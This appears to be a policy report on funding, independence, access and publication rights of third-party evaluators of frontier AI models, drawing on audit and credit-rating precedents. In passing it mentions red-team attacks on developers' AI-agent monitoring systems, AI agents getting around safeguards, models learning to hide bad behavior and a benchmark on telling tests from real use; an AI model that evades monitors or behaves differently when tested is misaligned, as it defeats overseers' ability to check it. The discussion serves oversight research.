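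According to Abdu and Jacobs, this gives the companies authority. If a company's tests count as standards, the company appears to be an expert on child safety or elections, as well as on building models. They link this to Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of cars and airplanes and called for more money for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping technical experts in charge.

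That seems a little unfair to Amodei, because Nguyen and colleagues also consider the science immature, even though they want a regulator soon. The broader argument is more persuasive, because being good at testing models doesn't qualify a company to decide how safe they should be.

Abdu and Jacobs don't think evaluators can solve the problem by copying ISO's procedures. They want agreed standards to come before the tests, with a say for experts in each kind of harm and for the people AI affects. That order would be hard to follow strictly, because a committee can't set a sensible limit until someone has tried to measure the danger. Evaluators could publish experimental tests in the meantime, as long as they said plainly that no one had agreed on a passing score.

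The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would call itself a standards body. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a biology test, the result would be an industry agreement. It could be useful, but few of the people at risk would have had any part in it. The authority could earn more trust by publishing its drafts, answering objections and giving votes to public health officials and independent biologists. That would probably slow it down, and speed is one of the main reasons for leaving the job to industry.

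## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Currently, an AI developer usually chooses the evaluator that tests its models against standards, and often pays the evaluator too. In finance, this arrangement is called issuer-pays, because the company that issues a bond pays the firm that rates it.

### What candor costs

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator expects to make $5 million in future profit from one developer and has found a serious problem. A harsh report would raise its chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, which would cost it $2.5 million in expected profit. If a regulator catches lenient reports 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed $25 million to make leniency the worse financial choice, since a 10% chance of losing $25 million also costs $2.5 million on average.

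Real penalties can be much smaller. The $745,000 fine on FTX's accountants, which Scholl cites, wouldn't offset the gain from leniency in the example even if the regulator caught every case. According to the SEC (2024), the firm also agreed to pay about $1.2 million over separate violations of independence rules and to accept limits on taking new audit clients. The SEC accused the firm of negligence in the FTX audits, not of going easy on a client to keep its business.

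Losing a license could hurt an evaluator more than a fine. But if the evaluator in the example had five clients worth $5 million each, losing them all would cost $25 million, just enough to offset the gain from leniency. Few companies train frontier models, so an evaluator with three or four of them as clients might still make more money by being lenient. Many evaluators would tell the truth anyway, out of professional pride or concern for their reputation, but it would be against their financial interest.

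California's SB 813 forbids fees that depend on an evaluator's findings, but that wouldn't change this calculation, because the pressure to be lenient comes from the prospect of the next contract. A regulator could check more reports. If it caught half of the lenient ones, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough. It could also stop developers from choosing their evaluators, so that a harsh report no longer put future business at risk.

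### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required many highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

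The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

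Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Misreporting was especially common for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

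The new system cut the rate of false "within the limit" readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

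The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report on an AI model might likewise change little if nobody is prepared to act on it.

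### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they couldn't measure what each contributed. They have some weaker evidence on the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks. When the bonuses began in the second year, auditors in the new system suddenly reported higher pollution, which is consistent with more honest reporting. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately when one of their clients had recently received a back-check.

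No such evidence isolates the effect of central payment, the part that proposals for AI most often borrow. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would work alone. If plants could choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still get more work. Without back-checks, an auditor could also take the higher fee and skip the measurements, or accept a secret payment from the plant.

More visits by government inspectors didn't solve the problem either. In a report for 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programs, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave preliminary results from a second part of the study. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

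The main experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with auditors. Gujarat was still persuaded, and its regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work in January 2015, according to 3ie.

This system would be harder to run for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so a plant couldn't easily predict who would audit it. If only two teams can test a model's biological capabilities, a developer can stay on good terms with both. Learning how a frontier developer works also takes time, so assigning a new evaluator for every release would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have to learn a complicated business. An AI evaluator could serve a fixed term of two or three years that the developer couldn't shorten or extend.

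### Credit ratings before and after 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975, US regulators began using ratings from three agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, to help decide how much capital brokerage firms had to hold. The regulators later gave a few more agencies this official role, but never defined what an agency had to do to qualify for it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

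Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency wouldn't give a bundle the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another agency, according to Scholl. The ratings proved badly wrong. Of the collateralized debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, 80% had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) in an earlier draft of their Gujarat paper.

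Those downgrades don't prove that payment caused the bad ratings, because the agencies could have made honest mistakes about the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two more revealing studies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that worked with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Some people at the agency evidently understood the risk better than its published ratings showed. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

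Congress passed a law on rating agencies in 2006, before the crash, and in 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to be paid upfront. A bank could then no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, though it could still take its next deal to another agency. Later rules require agencies to have effective internal controls, manage their conflicts of interest and give their boards specific oversight duties, according to a speech on the SEC's website (Kane, 2020).

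Congress nearly ended issuers' power to choose their rating agency. In May 2010, the Senate passed an amendment from Senator Al Franken under which an independent body would assign an agency to provide the first rating of each structured security, a category that includes bundled mortgages. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, then adopt the Senate's system unless it found an alternative that would better serve the public and investors (U.S. Code, 2010).

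SEC staff published the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) that December. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, the staff compared an assignment system with two alternatives: changing an existing program that gives rival agencies the information they need to publish ratings nobody has ordered, and changing how the agencies are paid. The summary also says the staff recommended that the SEC hold a roundtable. The SEC never adopted the assignment system.

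Issuers still typically pay for ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. By March 2024, ten agencies were federally registered, but the three that regulators recognized in 1975 earned 91% of the revenue. Ratings may have improved since the reforms, but the hardest test would be another lending boom, when banks have the most to gain from lenient ratings.

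Under the Franken plan, Congress made assignment the default but let the SEC decide whether something else would be better. The SEC studied the question and then held a roundtable. The lesson for AI is that a law requiring evaluators to be assigned would need to create the body that assigns them and set a date for it to start.

### Six ways to pay

The table compares six ways of paying AI evaluators.

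| Design | Who chooses the evaluator? | Independence | Stability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees with conflict rules | Developer | Weak, because the developer controls repeat business | Good in a growing market, but one large client can leave | Developer pays; little administration |
| Mandatory pooled fund | Fund administrator | Strong, if developers don't control the administrator | Strong, because the law compels payment | Developers pay for tests, repeat tests and administration |
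| User fees | Nobody; a public agency does the review | Strong against one company, weaker against the whole industry | Strong while lawmakers renew the fees | Developers pay; the agency must hire experts |
| Regulator-ordered review | Regulator or developer | Strong if the regulator chooses | Weak as an evaluator's main income, because orders are irregular | Developer pays, but only when the regulator orders a review |
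| Philanthropy | Developer and evaluator agree | Strong on money, weak on access | Weak, because donors can change priorities | Donors pay |
| Insurance | Insurer | Good for losses the policy covers | Depends on how many developers buy cover | Developers pay through premiums |

**Direct fees** are the quickest to arrange, and they already support companies such as Vals AI. Conflict-of-interest rules can remove some temptations. Kalkar and colleagues want to stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts financial auditors. But under these rules, a developer could still replace an evaluator it finds too strict.

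**A mandatory pooled fund** would remove that freedom. Under the proposal from Kalkar and colleagues, a law would require developers to pay into the fund in advance on a sliding scale. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators control would then choose an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the work, and the administrator would compare prices only among those whose plans, expertise and security were good enough. A developer could object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the evaluator found.

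The plan also reserves money for repeat tests, which neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could block. Given what happened in Gujarat, this reserve may matter as much as the central payment. A separate account would help new evaluators enter the field, giving the administrator more to choose from. The main danger is that evaluators would try to please the administrator instead of the companies. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a public body approve the fund's budget and an outside auditor check its accounts every year. They work for organizations in the AI evaluation field, some of which might benefit from such a fund.

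Developers could start a pool without waiting for a law. Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the low end would pay for many of the basic audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at $300,000 to $600,000 each, so cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle for these companies.

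A voluntary fund is less secure, because a company could stop contributing after a bad report. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms, is only partly protected against this. Meta put an initial $130 million, which it can't take back, into a trust that holds the board members' contracts. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

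Several parties, including Anthropic, support pooled funding. MINT reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, has also raised the idea of pooling industry funding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments to contribute too, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

For now, the companies that signed the September accord are choosing their own auditors, but they could agree to let an independent administrator choose the next ones.

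**User fees** from drug companies have helped fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues use this as a model for collecting money, but a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, whereas an AI developer can often hire a different evaluator. Congress must also renew the fees every five years, and the industry negotiates with the agency over how quickly it will review drugs. An AI agency that relied on fees could face similar pressure to work faster, even if no single developer could influence its findings.

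**Regulator-ordered reviews** work well when officials already suspect a problem. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person", an independent expert, to review a financial firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. For AI, the regulator should appoint the expert, because a developer has the most reason to want a lenient one when a problem is suspected. These reviews would supplement regular evaluations, because officials can't order a review of a problem they don't suspect.

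**Philanthropy** lets evaluators such as METR turn down developers' money, though METR still uses free access to the developers' models. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free usage credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT. AVERI took no payment for its audit of DeepMind. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and small to support the whole field.

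An evaluator that takes no fees may still hold back criticism to keep its access to a developer's models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". In the invented example, the $5 million could equally be the value of access to a developer's next model. Philanthropic funding fully solves the problem only if the developer also can't choose who gets access.

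**Insurers** have a more direct interest in accurate evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to developers who undergo credible outside assessments. But policies have limits, and an insurer that would pay at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $2 billion or $200 billion in damage. AI failures could also harm many customers at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clear liability laws first, so that developers know which harms they would have to pay for.

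A mandatory pooled fund looks like the best main source of money for regular evaluations, alongside regulator-ordered reviews of suspected problems and philanthropic funding for new methods. But any compulsory system has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it.

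### Would licensed evaluators compete to be lenient?

Fathom wants licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether developers meet safety outcomes set by the government. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers, so its support for private evaluators doesn't depend on money from the evaluators' clients.

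Scholl thinks the plan would repeat the failure of credit ratings. The rating agencies had government recognition too, but an agency that refused to give generous ratings lost business immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten its survival. Scholl expects IVOs to meet the government's minimum standard and then compete on speed and price. Customers might not object. Some might prefer a lightly checked model with better features, because most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. People who buy a building, by contrast, want it to meet the fire code because they could lose their money or their lives in a fire.

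Fathom would counter this danger by threatening evaluators with the loss of their license. The calculation with five clients suggests that this works only if the evaluator has a lot of business to lose or the government is likely to catch careless work. Rating agencies' mistakes could go unnoticed for years, so Scholl's case against a system that waits for bad outcomes is the stronger one. Regular repeat tests would make Fathom's plan more credible, because the government could catch a careless evaluator before anyone got hurt.

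Scholl also objects to the obvious remedy of having an outside body assign evaluators at random. He argues that evaluators would no longer have to compete for clients, and Fathom's plan relies on competition to produce better tests. Gujarat's experience suggests that assignment and competition can coexist. Auditors there couldn't win clients by being lenient, but the most accurate ones earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate. An AI fund could similarly give more work to evaluators whose results held up.

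The fund should not copy Gujarat's bonus formula, though, because it rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement. In AI, the better evaluator sometimes gets a different result. Suppose one team finds that a model can help someone evade DNA screening, and a second team misses it. A bonus for agreement would penalize the first team for its skill. The fund should instead ask the second team to try to reproduce the finding from the first team's records. It could then pay extra for finding dangerous abilities that another evaluator had missed, if a repeat test confirmed them.

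Kalkar and colleagues warn against paying evaluators more for finding more failures, since that would encourage them to exaggerate. A fund could reduce this risk by paying the same bonus for showing that an earlier alarm was false as for finding a failure. Evaluators would then have a reason to look for both missed failures and false alarms, and a developer that believed a report was unfair could ask the fund to have someone check it.

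## What must evaluators be able to see, publish and protect?

An evaluator paid from a neutral fund can still check only what the developer lets it see, and it may need the developer's permission to publish anything alarming it finds. Deeper access also brings a duty to protect information, because an evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets that their rivals, criminals and foreign spies would want.

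### What each level of access can support

The simplest way to test a model is to use it as a customer would. This shows how the public version behaves but little about the company behind it. The table lists five kinds of access and the conclusions each can support.

| What the evaluator can examine | What it could conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | How the public version behaved in the tests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
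| Unreleased versions, and versions without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How the company uses the model internally |
| Safeguards and internal monitoring systems | Whether an attacker or a misbehaving AI agent could get around them | Weaknesses the evaluator didn't think to try |
| Training records and internal logs | What happened in an incident; whether training may have taught a model to hide bad behavior | Events that nobody recorded |
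| Staff and decision records | Whether the company follows its own rules, and whether its public statements match its private evidence | Concealment by people who coordinate their stories |

SecureBio had the second kind of access when it tested the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has had kinds of access listed further down the table. In March 2026, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI in October. Questioning the public models would not have exposed these weaknesses, because customers don't interact with the monitoring systems.

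An evaluator can have one kind of access to a model without having the others. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can examine the internals of such a model without the developer's permission, but still can't read the training logs.

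The main standard for these arrangements is AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz of Transluce and coauthors wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum. It includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues cite Stosz's work in listing what evaluators need, including a system's intermediate states as well as its final answers. For an AI agent, the intermediate states could be the steps it took before reporting that a task was finished.

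AEF-1 can't make a developer cooperate, but its disclosures show readers where cooperation fell short. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four. In its AEF-1 disclosure, SecureBio notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days and that it had to narrow the assessment. Readers can therefore treat its failure to find a danger as weaker evidence that the danger is absent.

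SecureBio's experience is common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had little more access than the public, apart from a few pilots that gave deeper access. Developers can also refuse access altogether. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

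The developers' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose that developers commit to both funding and access, including access to internal models, in a single agreement lasting several years. This would prevent a company from quietly reducing an evaluator's access while continuing to pay it.

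### Evaluators inside the company

After pledging in September to embed outside evaluators, Anthropic published its terms with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that the company says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter.

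These terms are close to those in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which recommends giving evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues want the agreement to fix these rights in advance, so that a developer can't cut off access when an evaluator starts following up on a worrying finding.

Most of Anthropic's partners get less than METR. The company is developing three tiers:

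| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The arrangement is awkward for SecureBio, whose own policy doesn't let developers hide unfavorable findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

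Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, negotiate what they may see or dismiss them.

### Who controls publication?

Days before Anthropic published its terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might be very valuable to a competitor and also explain why a model had suddenly become better at hacking.

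On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more flexible by then. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

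Evaluators also need employees to speak to them freely. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three warned that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues.

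OpenAI, however, says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and says many of its researchers work productively with outside organizations, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and declined to debate the details.

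Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four groups that signed agreements with the company in November. Even so, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may decide that answering an evaluator's question is too risky. Developers could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with each evaluator and whom to ask when unsure.

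### What METR found at Anthropic, and what readers can check

On November 5, 2026, METR published its most ambitious assessment so far, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous new abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR staff carried out the study from August 12 to October 29, separately from the work of METR's embedded team.

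uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces part of the report in German, lists what METR could see. It included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own forecasts. METR also interviewed staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but considered this very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

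METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR also explained the weaknesses in its evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people had answered without much thought and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

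The agreement let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow future progress. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

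Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right choice (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is a serious safety argument, but the first is mainly about protecting Anthropic's business. Readers can't tell which reason applied to which redaction, or whether Anthropic would have removed as much for safety alone.

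I would still be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress sped up. The company had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends much more on METR's judgment. METR also saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and readers can't examine the analysis. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust it more than is ideal.

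Deep access still let METR find something that public documents alone could not have shown. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's statements about redactions are informative partly because they differ from one report to the next. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted beyond what the report noted. It made a similar statement after two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to beSpacific (2026). Readers of the Anthropic report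 can therefore see that much more is hidden in it than in METR's earlier work.

### Protecting the developers' secrets

METR, which has access to several developers' unreleased models, already faces the espionage risk that Nguyen and colleagues raise for a future regulator. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a credential for public models and used about $600,000 worth of access. METR was slow to notice, partly because the developer had provided the access for free and so sent no bill. In the second, attackers probed METR's systems while a mistake had left some sensitive model output exposed. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses, hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

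METR sorts its data into four categories, from published results up to highly sensitive information such as training methods and internal incidents. It puts the two most sensitive categories behind information barriers. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the team embedded at the company. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who can challenge the team's reasoning.

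A security baseline would set the minimum protection for each kind of data. METR earned a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an outside accountant examines the design of an organization's security controls on a particular date. A Type II report, which also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, would be a sensible minimum for any evaluator that stores unreleased models' outputs on its own systems, though small groups would need time and money to get one.

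Anthropic has started setting its own security requirements for outside evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. If every developer did this, METR would have to satisfy several sets of rules, and a developer could use its rules to exclude an evaluator it disliked. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that designates evaluators also check the evaluators' security and vet their staff, or hire a trusted third party to do so. An evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its designation and face legal action.

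The evaluator can work with the most sensitive material in a controlled environment, such as a secure room or a company laptop that prevents copying. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving each person only the access they need, logging what they do and setting terms for cutting off access after a breach. But they warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine its independence. For instance, a developer could learn from the logs which employees had been helping the evaluator. A neutral body could hold the logs and release them only for a security investigation. It could also keep a sealed copy of the evidence in case someone later disputed the findings.

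Tiered disclosure would give each audience as much information as it needs. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities for cleared officials. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and share anonymized lessons from many evaluations with the people who write standards. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it found and what it couldn't assess.

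### Who should judge a claim of secrecy?

A developer can have good or bad reasons for redacting a report, so someone else should be able to read the redacted text and judge whether hiding it is justified. METR has tried this in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, where it saw additional nonpublic evidence and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025). This is better than taking Anthropic's word for it, but METR depends on Anthropic for future access.

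A columnist in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. The public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want an arbitration authority to make binding decisions when a developer refuses to give an evaluator information. If the information never arrives, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't get a passing result by hiding evidence.

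Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already works somewhat like this for researchers who study the risks of very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show, among other things, that their request is necessary and proportionate, that they are independent of commercial interests and that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to provide the data. The platform can object that sharing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

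At Anthropic, by contrast, the company chose METR and set the limits of its access. A version of Article 40 for AI would move those decisions to a regulator. It would need to be faster than Article 40, which gives a platform 15 days to object and the regulator another 15 to decide, so one dispute could last longer than the 20 business days that AEF-1 suggests for a whole evaluation. AI evaluators also need to run experiments on unreleased models, which is harder to arrange safely than handing over data.

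### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can test a released model without partnering with its developer, but they take a legal risk. Safety researchers may need to try to get around a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of service often forbid. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue.

According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for a legal "safe harbor" to protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that people who test software for security flaws have established rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but AI researchers don't. A flaw in one model may also affect every company that has built a product on it.

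Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research into bias or deception rather than security flaws.

A safe harbor for AI could protect researchers who use only their own accounts, avoid other people's data and report serious dangers privately before publishing. It shouldn't protect anyone who breaks into a company's systems or publishes instructions for building a weapon. Charnock and colleagues want similar legal protection written into the contracts of invited evaluators, whom the company could otherwise sue.

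## Is AI evaluation mature enough to license?

An evaluator could have full access to a model, neutral funding and the right to publish, and still rely on a test that doesn't show what people think it shows. A government that licenses an evaluator is telling customers and courts that the evaluator is competent, so it needs to know what a competent evaluator can establish. Existing laws offer little help. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on what those protocols should be.

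### Validity, reliability and generalization

A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A biology quiz, for example, might measure how many facts a model knows rather than how much it could help someone in a laboratory. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the flaws in AI benchmarks and highlights evidence that scores on safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability. A developer could therefore improve its safety score by training a more capable model, without doing anything to make it safer.

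A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found two ways to lose reliability without noticing. The study asked models to judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or real use. About 11% of the variation in the judgments came from which model had produced the real-use records, enough to change how the judging models ranked. Questions that worked well with one judging model could also do little better than guesswork with another. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems, but an evaluator that hadn't looked for them could have published the wrong ranking.

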